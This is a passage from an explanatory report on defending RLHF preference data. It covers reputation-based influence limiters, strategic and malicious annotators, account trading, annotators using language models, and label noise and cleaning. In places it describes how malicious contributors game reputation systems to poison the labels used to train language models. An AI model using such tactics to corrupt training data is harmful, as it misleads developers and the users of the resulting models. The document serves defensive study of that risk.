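Lowering ρ₀ reduces the limit on damage but raises the limit on lost information by a smaller factor. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the damage limit per sensor from 0.2 to 0.02. With the values of z and h from the paper's experiment, it raises the full limit on lost information only from 10.4 to 19.3. Over a long project, it therefore makes sense to start people with very little trust.

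### The Strasbourg experiment

Radanovic and Faltings tested the limiter on hourly nitrogen dioxide levels at 116 locations in Strasbourg, which came from a physical model based on emissions and actual measurements. The data covered four weeks, one from each season, and they repeated it 12 times to get 8,064 rounds. In each round, 40 simulated private sensors and one trusted sensor moved among the locations. Ten of the private sensors were honest and 30 were malicious.

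The malicious sensors followed one of four strategies, in which a false reading was always a low one, around 10 parts per billion:

| Strategy | Behaviour | Beta reputation with a cut-off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vary | Honest for 1,000 rounds, then always false | Limited the damage |
| Deceive | False only when reputation is at least 0.5 | Failed |
| Vary and Deceive | Honest for 1,000 rounds, then Deceive | Failed |
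| Cover | Honest for 1,000 rounds, then false only when reputation is at least 0.5 and pollution is at least 35 parts per billion | Failed |

The researchers compared each system's map with one made from the honest sensors alone. Beta reputation's average shortfall stayed clearly above zero for the three strategies where it failed, and was still growing for two of them. The limiter's came close to zero for all four strategies. Beta reputation often did worse in practice than the limiter's theoretical worst case.

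Three of the four strategies use 0.5, the Beta system's cut-off, as their trigger, so the test was harder on Beta reputation than on the limiter. But the damage limit doesn't depend on the strategy, and the proof against cut-offs applies to more than the Beta formula.

The guarantee on lost information is weaker than the experimental results. Radanovic and Faltings estimate that an honest sensor scored about 0.002 per round, or 16 units over the whole run. The theorem allows the server to lose up to 10.4 of those units. By the same estimates, an honest sensor needs about 2,300 hourly rounds, or more than three months, to raise its reputation from 0.1 to 1, the level at which the server uses half its readings.

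### A version for preference labels

No published study appears to have used the limiter on preference labels. The version here is a construction from its parts:

| Crowdsensing | Preference labelling |
|---|---|
| Pollution map | Reward model |
| One reading | A batch of one annotator's labels |
| Trusted sensor | A held-out set of pairs labelled by experts |
| Score | Change in the reward model's accuracy on the expert pairs when the developer adds the batch |

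The developer has to decide how large a change in accuracy gets a score of 1. Suppose one batch can move accuracy by at most 1 percentage point, and the developer gives a change of that size a score of 1. If an annotator's batches each add 0.2 points, their reputation would grow by 10% per batch, and after about 25 batches the developer would be using half of their labels. The damage limit would be 0.2 points per annotator, or 6 points for 30 malicious annotators. If a score of 1 meant 100 points instead, the same annotator would need about 2,300 batches to have half of their labels used, and the damage limit would be 20 points per annotator, which is too high to be useful.

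Measuring such small changes is hard. If a batch randomly changes which response the reward model scores higher in ten of 500 expert pairs, accuracy typically moves by 0.6 points, three times the good annotator's real contribution. The variance of the scores is then larger than their average, so the theorem no longer limits how much good work the developer discards. With 5,000 expert pairs and the same rate of random changes, accuracy would typically move by only 0.2 points, and the theorem's condition would hold.

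It would also be expensive to train the reward model with and without every batch. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, can estimate the difference from a single trained model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to individual preference labels, which is the closest relative of this construction. For each label they calculate

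influence = −(gradient of the loss on the expert set) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the label's own loss)

where H describes the curvature of the training loss. The result estimates how the loss on the expert set would change if the label counted slightly more in training. A positive value means that the label makes the fit worse. Adding up the values for one annotator's batch would give a rough version of the limiter's score, with the sign reversed, although Min and colleagues did not score annotators this way.

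A test of the method used 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with some labels reversed to favour longer answers. In about 80% of cases, a randomly chosen reversed label had a higher influence value than a randomly chosen untouched one, compared with about 60% for other statistical methods. In the original data, people checked the 100 labels the method rated most harmful and judged 47 wrong, compared with 13 in a random hundred. They judged another 38 correct, so a developer that excluded all 100 would lose nearly as many good labels as bad ones.

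As few as 50 expert-labelled pairs were enough for this test. That is encouraging, but spotting one deliberate bias across a whole dataset is easier than measuring one person's small effect on accuracy.

Min and colleagues also tried using influence to advise annotators rather than restrict them. In a simulation, an expert and a non-expert gave different weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Adjusting the non-expert's weights according to the influence values raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%.

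*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) goes further and learns a weight for every label. Its method repeatedly trains a reward model, calculates how each weight affected the model's performance on a small trusted set, and adjusts the weights. With 155,577 labels from Arena and a trusted set of science, maths and coding pairs, the loss on separate test pairs was 0.578. The best method that kept only the highest-scoring labels reached 0.619, and training on all labels equally gave about 0.68. This favours weights over cut-offs, though the methods also scored the labels differently. The method weights labels rather than people, and it does not limit one person's total effect.

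A developer without expert labels might use other evidence as the reference. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using known performance gaps between models to filter and weight unvetted users' labels.

### What does not carry over

The pollution server starts each round with a fresh map, so a false reading does no harm after that round, but a bad batch of labels stays in the training set. Developers also usually shuffle all the labels together before training, so a batch's effect on the final model may differ from the change they measured when they first added it.

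Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, split a preference dataset into nine sources and trained language models on them one after another, using relatives of DPO. Changing the order changed the models' preferences by at most twice as much as repeating the same training with a different random seed, which is some reassurance that the order matters little. But those sources were large, whereas the average annotator in MultiPref supplied about 184 labels, whose effect could easily be smaller than the difference between two training runs.

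The damage limit also does not account for joint effects. Suppose a false batch pushes several reward gaps in the wrong direction without reversing the ranking of any expert pair. It scores 0, so the liar keeps their reputation. An honest batch that would otherwise have added a full point of accuracy then adds only 0.4, and the limiter does not count the missing 0.6 against anyone. Similarly, if two honest annotators supply equally useful labels about the same subject, the first gets most of the credit.

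The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, deals with this by averaging a contributor's added value over every group they could join. Normally this requires training a model for each group, or 511 models for nine sources. Tamine and colleagues prove that under ideal training the effects of separate sources add up, so nine models are enough to estimate all 511. Training would then be manageable even for 227 annotators, but the Shapley value only measures how much each one contributes and doesn't limit it.

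The expert set is a more serious problem because it determines whose preferences count. Min and colleagues deliberately chose expert pairs in which the better answer was concise, so that labels favouring length would look harmful. They call such labels "negatively-contributing", but the result would be different with an expert set that favoured detail. When they took the expert pairs from HelpSteer2 instead of Anthropic's dataset, the detection figure fell from 80% to 62%.

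When experts with majority values judge value-laden batches, the limiter would treat a careful annotator with minority values like the factory owner. The proof doesn't depend on why someone's scores are negative, so it limits dissenters as well as liars to almost no influence.

An attacker can also behave well on the subjects in the expert set and lie about others. In Strasbourg, the trusted sensor moved around the city, so a lie about any location could be caught. A developer would similarly need to keep drawing new expert pairs from the same prompts that annotators see.

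A pollution server must publish its map before the trusted reading arrives, but a developer can test a batch on the expert set before deciding whether to use it. The developer could therefore reject harmful batches without keeping a reputation score. The score is still useful when a single test is too noisy to trust, or when the developer lacks the resources to test every batch.

### Annotators who exaggerate to gain influence

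The factory owner wants to spoil the result, but contributors may also misreport to pull it towards their own views. If two people rate an answer 4 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 7, the average is 5 when the third person reports honestly. The third person can raise it to 6 by giving the answer a 10.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, proposed an early remedy for language models. Each annotator reports a probability that answer A is better than answer B. The developer trains on the weighted average of these probabilities, releases the model and learns from customers which answer they actually preferred. It then updates each annotator's weight:

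new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where α sets how severe the penalties are. Exaggeration doesn't pay under this rule. An annotator who believes that A has a 70% chance of being preferred expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, but 0.30 from reporting 1. Someone who wants as much weight as possible therefore does best by reporting honestly.

Hao and Duan also prove that the developer's average error approaches that of the best single annotator over time, which isn't true of a plain average or a median. But progress may be slow. With 100 annotators and weekly updates, the guarantee still allows an average excess error of about 0.45 after two years, while always answering 50% would give an error of only 0.25. Progress was faster in their simulation, but the simulation used randomly generated preferences and outcomes.

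The remedy depends on customers revealing a right answer for each pair. Hao and Duan treat an annotator's preference as a prediction of what customers will prefer, so an annotator who reports unusual tastes is given less weight. Liu, Wang and colleagues add that a model's performance after release is a delayed and noisy measure of any one annotator's work, because it reflects all the annotators' labels at once.

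Annotators in this model care only about their weight. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider it more realistic that they care about how the final model behaves. They analyse methods that estimate a reward function for each person and then maximise the total. In an example based on theirs, one annotator cares only about accuracy and another only about warmth:

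| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Total if both are honest | Total if the first pretends to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The model gives answer A when the annotators report honestly. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, the model gives answer B, and the first gains 0.25 while the second loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in this way.

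They also prove that making a method strategyproof, so that nobody can ever gain by misreporting, can greatly reduce its benefit. In the worst case, any strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the total possible benefit, or a tenth with ten annotators. This follows from a classic result in voting theory that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

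Their own method allows a small incentive to lie in order to get a better result. It estimates each annotator's reward function separately, takes the median weight for each quality, such as warmth, and chooses the model that does best under cautious assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. If three people give warmth weights of 0, 0.4 and 1, the median is 0.4. If the third person claims a weight of 5 instead, the median stays at 0.4, while the average rises from 0.47 to 1.8. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator labels more pairs, provided a model can vary each quality independently of the others.

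This seems to contradict Hao and Duan's finding that a median fails, but their annotators each want the developer to pick their own answer, so they all have reason to report what they expect the others to report. The median has another drawback when there are two camps. If six annotators give warmth a weight of 1 and four give it −1, the median is 1 and the four have no effect. The average would be 0.2.

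Another approach makes no assumptions about motives. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2024) assume that an attacker has manipulated some fraction of the data and look for methods that still work. Radanovic, who co-designed the influence limiter, worked on this paper and on *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026). The limiter needs no assumption about the fraction of bad data, but it needs a trusted reference.

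### Fixed weights and earned weights

Ordinary RLHF may be harder to manipulate than these results suggest. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on everybody's pooled labels has the same effect, on average, as picking a random annotator for each question and answering as that person would. If 73% of annotators choose answer A, the model gives A 73% of the time. Annotators gain nothing by lying under this kind of random selection, because their vote matters only when they are picked, and then they want the model to give the answer they actually prefer. They also can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer an answer, because they can only vote for A or B.

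The result requires that annotators always choose the answer they prefer, that training prompts match those the model will face, and that the model samples between two answers in proportion to the votes. Annotators can gain by lying when there are more than two answers and the model favours the one with the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that reward models can behave like a Borda count, in which an answer's score depends on how often it beats the other answers. An annotator who wants A to win can then vote for a poor answer C over A's main rival B, which lowers B's score.

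The random lottery can also serve people badly, for example when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. In the worst case, the loss is unlimited. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the lottery to four sets of real choices, including 2,387 people's preferences between language model answers. The loss was limited, but some people were still worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The researchers suggest setting a minimum benefit for each person and maximising the total benefit within that constraint. This is almost the reverse of the influence limiter, because it gives extra weight to people the result would otherwise harm.

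The lottery removes the incentive to lie only if the developer fixes the weights before seeing any labels. Reputation scoring breaks this condition because annotators' labels determine their future weight. If the developer rewards agreement with the majority, an annotator can vote with the majority on pairs they don't care about and use the extra weight on the few they do. This applies the Cover strategy from Strasbourg to opinions. A cap based on an expert set would limit the damage as measured by the experts, but it would also reward annotators for hiding their own views, as a bonus for matching experts does.

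## Identity, account history and reputation on labelling platforms

The influence limiter caps the damage each account can do, but one person may have many accounts. At a starting reputation of 0.1, someone with 40 accounts could do 8 units of damage instead of 0.2. Forty is a plausible number. In AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation of the trade in labelling accounts, a man in Kenya who says he manages a team of annotators complains that the labelling platform Outlier has blocked 40 of his accounts.

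A developer could bring the cap for 40 accounts back to 0.2 by starting each one at 0.0025, but honest newcomers would then wait much longer for their work to count. If a good annotator's reputation grows by 10% per batch, the developer would be using half of their labels after about 63 batches, compared with about 25 at a starting reputation of 0.1. A platform can give newcomers a higher starting reputation if it makes it harder for one person to open a second account.

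### Attacks on a reputation system

Mousa and colleagues catalogue the ways in which participants can cheat a crowdsensing system. Most have a close counterpart in preference labelling:

| Attack | Labelling counterpart | Suggested defence |
|---|---|---|
| Re-entry | A dismissed annotator returns under a new name | Strong authentication |
| Sybil (many accounts at once) | One person labels the same pair several times | Strong authentication |
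| Collusion | A group agrees on its answers in advance | Don't define good work by consensus |
| On-off | An annotator alternates careful and careless work | Keep a long history and also measure current behaviour |
| Reputation lag | A trusted annotator rushes through many labels before anyone checks them | Update scores at once |
| Discrimination | An annotator is careful on one project and careless on another | Keep one record across projects |
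| False location | An annotator pretends to live in another country | None given |
| False feedback | A reviewer marks down good annotators or passes a friend's bad work | Evaluate the feedback too |

The ability to rejoin under a new account limits how severely a platform can punish an annotator. Beta reputation gives newcomers a score of 0.5, so annotators with lower scores gain by starting again if new accounts are free.

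Holding several accounts at once is more dangerous, because one person can then outvote others. Suppose a platform collects three labels per pair from randomly chosen accounts. Someone with 10% of the accounts would control at least two of the three labels on 2.8% of pairs, and someone with 30% would do so on 21.6%. Scores based on agreement make this worse, because they reward accounts that copy each other.

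Radanovic and Faltings proved that alternating behaviour defeats any fixed cut-off, but in labelling a change in quality isn't good evidence of cheating, because the annotator may have moved from code to poetry. Delay is easier to deal with in labelling than in sensing, because a developer can check a batch of labels before using it, though the annotator may then have to wait for their pay.

### Approval ratings on Mechanical Turk

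The best-studied reputation score in online work is the approval rating on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It is the percentage of a worker's submitted tasks that requesters, the people who post them, have accepted. Requesters can restrict a task to workers above a minimum rating, commonly 95%, but they can't look up a worker's rating.

Two experiments published in 2014 tested whether the rating predicts good work. In the first, 694 American workers filled in personality questionnaires, and about 70% of them also received three attention checks, including a question about whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television.

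| | Rating above 95% | Rating below 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 458 | 236 |
| Failed at least one check | 2.6% | 33.9% |
| Reported a fatal heart attack | 0.4% | 16.4% |
| Internal consistency of answers about enjoying hard thinking (maximum 1) | 0.950 | 0.865 |

The rating clearly separated careful workers from careless ones. Self-reported ratings would have worked less well, since 36% of the low-rated group claimed a rating above 95%.

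For the second experiment, the researchers lowered the limit for the low-rated group to 90%. They recruited 537 highly rated workers in under two days but only 30 low-rated ones in ten days, even after raising the pay from 70 cents to $1, so they dropped the low-rated group and compared highly rated workers with different amounts of experience. Of those with more than 500 completed tasks, 80.3% passed all three new attention checks, compared with 70.9% of those with fewer than 100.

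The researchers concluded that a high rating makes attention checks unnecessary. That seems too strong, because between a fifth and nearly a third of the highly rated workers failed at least one new check. But the new checks were probably harder, and one required some arithmetic. Experienced workers may also have recognised the old checks, which had been in use for several years.

About 43% of the less experienced group said they had completed more than 100 tasks, although the platform's records should have excluded anyone who had. The researchers attributed this to exaggeration, but people who had also completed tasks on a second account could have been answering truthfully.

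Low-rated workers may be scarce because bad workers have left, or because requesters have inflated ratings by approving too much bad work. The researchers thought the first explanation more likely, but it is easy to see why requesters would approve bad work. To reject a task, they have to check it, withhold the worker's pay and possibly argue about it, while approving it takes no effort.

Even a small reluctance to reject can make ratings nearly useless. Suppose requesters always accept careful work:

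| Share of a worker's tasks done carelessly | Rating if requesters reject half of careless work | Rating if they reject one careless task in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 75% | 97.5% |
| All | 50% | 95% |

If only one in 20 careless submissions is rejected, a requester would need to set the minimum rating above 97.5% to exclude a worker who is careless half the time. Ratings were already this close to 100% in the second experiment, where the average reported rating was above 99% in both experience groups.

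The 2014 results are also old, and a language model can now answer the question about the heart attack. In the video-quality experiments of 2025, screening with new gold questions rejected 38.8% of submissions from Mechanical Turk. That is a reason not to rely on a rating alone, although the figure can't show how much the workforce has changed, because the task and the test were different.

### Records at labelling companies

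Labelling companies keep their own records of annotators, and some of these records have leaked. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, listed contractors' email addresses in public Google spreadsheets, next to labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider, adds that one file was titled "Good and Bad Folks" and that others named people the company had "mistakenly banned".

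Contractors said anyone with the link could edit some of these documents. If that included the lists of cheaters, a stranger could have ruined or repaired an annotator's reputation without submitting any work. A record that outsiders can rewrite is a worse problem than the dishonest raters Mousa and colleagues worry about.

### Accounts for sale and rent

An account's score also loses its meaning when someone other than the original owner does the work. Outlier sets pay by country, according to AlgorithmWatch, so an account from a rich country is worth money to somebody in a poorer one. Some people buy such accounts. Others work on an account that the original owner keeps, and split the earnings with the owner.

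When AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as customers, a man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an account using one reporter's supposed Spanish identity and said he prepared ten accounts a day. Another seller asked for $70, then $30 more, then another $50, and never handed over an account. When the reporters advertised for people to work on an account for 40% of its earnings, one applicant replied that the owner of a Canadian account was paying him 50%.

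These are mostly unverified claims by sellers, at least one of whom was a scammer. But the market extends beyond a few chats. Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports that Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real or fake accounts, and that Facebook's owner, Meta, removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. The number of groups doesn't show what share of preference labels comes from traded accounts.

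Someone who buys an account inherits the seller's record, so the account can keep a good score for a while even if the new user is careless. Giving older work less weight limits this, as it does when an annotator turns dishonest.

The new user may also be good at the job. The man working on the Canadian account said he had experience in maths, chemistry and biology, and that poor work gets accounts suspended, which gives him a reason to be careful. If the developer wants to know which of two proofs is correct, it matters little whether the annotator is in Nairobi or Toronto. But if the dataset is meant to record what Canadians prefer, the label is wrong even if the annotator chose honestly, and neither gold questions nor repeated items will reveal the error.

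Platforms respond with identity checks. Under Scale's privacy policy, as summarised in EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*, the company and its suppliers may collect selfies, images of government ID, and audio or video recordings at sign-up and periodically afterwards. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it also uses "real-time behavioral signals" and deactivates suspicious accounts.

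Checking identity documents works fairly well to stop a dismissed annotator from rejoining, if they have no one else's papers. It works much less well against account renting, because the real owner can pass each check and then let someone else do the work. To detect renting, the platform has to monitor the work itself. Mercor, another company that supplies training data, does this on some projects. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, describes a former journalist who could take a job there only if she accepted a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer.

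### Answers from a language model

Even when the right person is using an account, they may let a language model make the judgement. In 2023, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated from keystrokes and the style of the text that 33% to 46% had used a language model. The sample was small, and people have more reason to use a model for writing than for choosing the better of two answers, so the estimate doesn't apply directly to preference labels.

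Labelling companies have had the same problem. Scale AI ran a programme for Google that was meant to employ subject experts. Internal documents obtained by Inc. describe large amounts of spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Futurism reports that Scale AI still paid the spammers in many cases. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary of interviews with annotators, reports that they use private WhatsApp groups to exchange advice on having AI models do their work.

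A reputation system may reward this. Suppose ten annotators label pairs on which people split 73 to 27. Six choose for themselves, while the other four paste each pair into the same model, which always gives the same answer. Each annotator's score is their average agreement with the other nine:

| What the model chooses | Score of those who choose for themselves | Score of those who use the model |
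|---|---|---|
| Always the more popular answer | 66% | 82% |
| The less popular answer on one pair in five | 62% | 76% |

The model's users score higher mainly because they always agree with each other. This remains true in the second row, where the model often disagrees with people. When the model picks the less popular answer, its four votes and a few human ones are enough for that answer to win about half the time and tie another third of the time. When that answer wins, the model's mistake becomes the majority view, and the people who disagree lose reputation.

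When four of ten annotators submit the same model's choice instead of their own, the developer has paid for ten opinions and received seven, one of them counted four times. It could have bought the model's choice directly for much less. Typically, at least one of the four would have preferred the other answer, so the data show more agreement than there is among the annotators.

Consistency checks have the same weakness. A model that always repeats itself matches on 100% of repeated pairs. Swapping the order of the two answers is of limited help. The AI judges that Jha tested kept their verdict on 55% to 76% of swapped pairs, and the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* matched on 68.0% of repeats, so a developer couldn't tell a person from a model by the match rate alone. Most gold questions won't help either, because they have clear answers that a good model will find.

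Reviewers can examine written justifications, though annotators can have a model write those too. When an annotator only clicks on the preferred response, reviewers can check only how the annotator behaved while choosing, such as how long they spent on the pair or whether they copied the text into another window.

Detectors also flag honest annotators. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 annotators secretly use a model, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 900 annotators who used a model and 450 who didn't, so a third of its flags are false. An annotator who chose the preferred response themselves, and used a model only to correct the grammar of their justification, might also be flagged.

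### Privacy and a lasting record

All of these checks work better when a platform has more information about its annotators and keeps it longer. But an annotator who has compared hundreds of answers about abortion, religion and immigration has probably revealed their views on all three, and tying their account to a passport links those views to a name.

Software that might expose a rented account also records a great deal about honest annotators, and such monitoring has already led to legal complaints. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000 and objects to "invasive biometric verification". According to EconoTimes, the French complaint alleges that a tracking tool logged cursor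 movements and keyboard input. Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that its practices are disclosed and require consent.

Crowdsensing researchers face a similar conflict, because a series of readings from one phone shows where its owner has been. Christin, Roßkopf and colleagues (2013), in *IncogniSense*, designed a system in which participants regularly change their pseudonym but keep their reputation. It relies on blind signatures, with which an office can certify a message without seeing its contents or later recognising who asked for the signature. In each period, the system works as follows:

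1. The participant creates a new pseudonym, and a reputation manager signs it blindly. The manager signs only one per registered participant, which prevents Sybil attacks.
2. The participant sends readings under the pseudonym. The application server scores them and passes the scores to the manager, who credits the pseudonym's account.
3. Before the period ends, the participant converts the balance into tokens. The manager signs each with a key that stands for a particular value, so nobody can change what a token is worth.
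4. The participant deposits the tokens in the account of the next pseudonym. The manager checks that nobody has used them before.

Even when participants change pseudonyms, their scores can link the old one to the new. If one pseudonym has by far the highest score this week and another has exactly the same score next week, they probably belong to the same person. Participants therefore carry over less than they have earned. They can round down, for example to a multiple of 50, so that 62 and 87 both become 50. They can also split the score into tokens, such as 50, 10 and 10 for a score of 70, and either discard some at random or lower the value of each by a random amount.

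Protecting privacy this way can limit how much reputation a participant builds up. Suppose a participant earns 10 points per period and keeps each token with a probability of 80%. If discarded tokens are lost for good, the average balance before each transfer levels off at 50 points, however long the person takes part. The effect is the same as ageing with λ = 0.8, except that the loss is random. Changing pseudonym every five minutes used only 2.3% more energy on the Android phones that Christin and colleagues tested.

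A labelling company could separate its records in a similar way. The payroll department would know each annotator's name, while the people handling the labels would see only a monthly pseudonym and a rounded score. But the company couldn't compare an annotator's answers with those from earlier months, or find all the old labels of somebody it had caught cheating. Newcomers would need to start with the lowest possible score, since anyone with a lower score than a newcomer would gain by abandoning their tokens. Limiting each registered person to one pseudonym also wouldn't prevent them from renting it out.

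### What a wrong score costs the annotator

An annotator can lose their income because of a wrong score, while the developer loses some useful labels. On Mechanical Turk, when a task is rejected, the worker isn't paid for it and their approval rating falls. A worker with 94 approvals out of 100 tasks needs 20 more in a row to get back to 95%, and must earn them on tasks that don't require that rating. Six unfair rejections would hardly change the rating of someone who has completed 10,000 tasks, so newcomers bear most of the risk.

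AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an annotator in India who spent about three days comparing pairs of AI answers for Outlier and earned $20 to $30. The platform then sent an email accusing the annotator of breaking its policy, suspended the account and paid nothing. The annotator asked for an explanation and didn't get a proper reply. A petition, *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, alleges that this has happened to hundreds of people and demands written explanations and an appeal process. These are the workers' own accounts, and some suspended annotators may have cheated, but the list of people "mistakenly banned" shows that some had not.

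A platform can make such mistakes even when its test is sound. Suppose it gives each annotator 20 gold questions per batch and dismisses anyone who gets fewer than 16 right. An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a 4.3% chance of failing a batch by chance, and a 36% chance of failing at least one in ten. If the platform allows a simple appeal, in which annotators who fail can answer a second set of 20 questions before being dismissed, the risk of dismissal over ten batches drops to about 2%. Someone who guesses still has a 99% chance of failing both sets.

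Retesting can't help if the developer's answer is wrong. An annotator who found a bug that the developer missed in a neat program would fail the same question every time, and only an explanation would reveal the error. Asking for reasons can also show whether an annotator was careless, read the instructions differently or has unusual values. Reviewing those reasons takes time, but so does recruiting a replacement annotator.

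Platforms have a legitimate reason to be vague, since telling people which gold question they failed helps them and their friends to recognise it. They could instead explain failures with retired questions, or show the full evidence only to an independent reviewer. They can also tell someone whether the problem was accuracy, identity or suspected use of AI without revealing the question. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation metrics among the problems of the job. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work gives people in the EU who work through such platforms a right to written reasons when a platform suspends their account, and to a human review.

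Mechanical Turk workers can also rate the requesters who pay them. They do this on Turkopticon, a website independent of Amazon, partly to warn each other about requesters who refuse to pay. In an experimental audit, working for requesters with good ratings paid 40% more per hour.

Unfair suspensions can make the identity problem worse. Some annotators in *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* kept several accounts in case they lost one for breaking the rules. Annotators who could expect a fair hearing would have less need for a spare account.

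## Removing annotators, removing labels or modelling disagreement

Suspending an annotator makes sense only if the errors come mainly from particular people. A developer can also drop individual labels, train with a method that expects some labels to be wrong, or treat disagreement as real and model it. Dropping labels and changing the training method don't require the developer to know who gave which label.

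### How much wrong labels harm a model

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the harm from labelling errors by adding them deliberately. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true preferences. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which were grouped into four pairs, and the reward model's scores determined the preferred answer in each pair. The researchers reversed some of these preferences, trained the language model on them with DPO, and counted how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers above the starting model's.

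At error rates below 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Errors spread equally across all pairs and errors mainly on close pairs had similar effects. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model beat the starting model more than half the time.

Later experiments with newer models also found a steady decline. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, reversed random labels in UltraFeedback and compared each trained model with one trained on the original labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, did the same with Anthropic's dataset and a set of Reddit summaries, but compared each trained model with its starting model. The win rates for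 ordinary DPO, in per cent, were:

| Model and data | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, UltraFeedback | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Anthropic | 85.4 | – | 80.4 | – | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit | 72.2 | – | 64.6 | – | 56.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Anthropic | 75.4 | – | 68.2 | – | 58.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Reddit | 73.9 | – | 65.4 | – | 54.5 |

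The effect on reward models varied more. When a reward model trained on Anthropic's data chose the best of 20 answers, reversing 20% of its training labels lowered the win rate by 1.7 points with Llama and 7.9 points with Qwen.

These are all small models, and the largest models may react differently. Random reversals are also less harmful than many real mistakes, because they don't all push in the same direction. Gao and colleagues put the share of wrong labels in real datasets at 20% to 40%. But they count any label that differs from a reference, such as an expert's judgement, so their figure includes differences of taste.

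### Dropping labels that reward models contradict

A developer can use a committee of existing reward models to check labels, as Yeh and colleagues did in 2024 with the eight models from their study of Anthropic's dataset. They reversed the 7% of labels that all eight models contradicted, because most of these had looked like plain mistakes. Among the pairs about harmlessness, they removed those where only one to three models agreed with the label, since both answers were often bad. They kept everything else, including the pairs on which people's tastes seemed to differ.

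On 77 of 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged a model trained on the cleaned data to be at least as good as one trained on the original data. That figure counts ties as successes, so a model that was only equally good could also score well above 50%. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was apparently tested on pairs from its own version of the dataset, and the cleaned pairs would have been easier to predict.

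The follow-up by Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. For each version of the data, they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and had a separate reward model score its answers. Five of the results were:

| Treatment | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of six reward models contradict | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
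| Reverse those labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o contradicts | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Keep only the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing labels by majority vote gave the best score on all four datasets. Reversing the same labels was always worse, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it halved the score. Reversal helps if an annotator mixed up a good answer and a bad one, but if both answers are bad, either label is misleading. Removal was less reliable with four other language models, raising the score in 11 of 16 tests and lowering it in 5.

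Some of the benefit of cleaning may come from removing poor prompts rather than from finding wrong labels. The method in the last row of the table chooses complex prompts without using the labels, yet it clearly beat no cleaning on two datasets. Yeh and Li also read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings and vague questions.

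A filter can also remove close pairs instead of contradictions. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs on which their reward model was confident, apparently whether or not it agreed with the label. With a confidence threshold of 80%, this improved the trained model when errors were concentrated in close pairs, even though it removed more than half the data. It didn't help when labels were reversed at random, because the share of wrong labels among the remaining pairs stayed the same.

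### What a committee may remove

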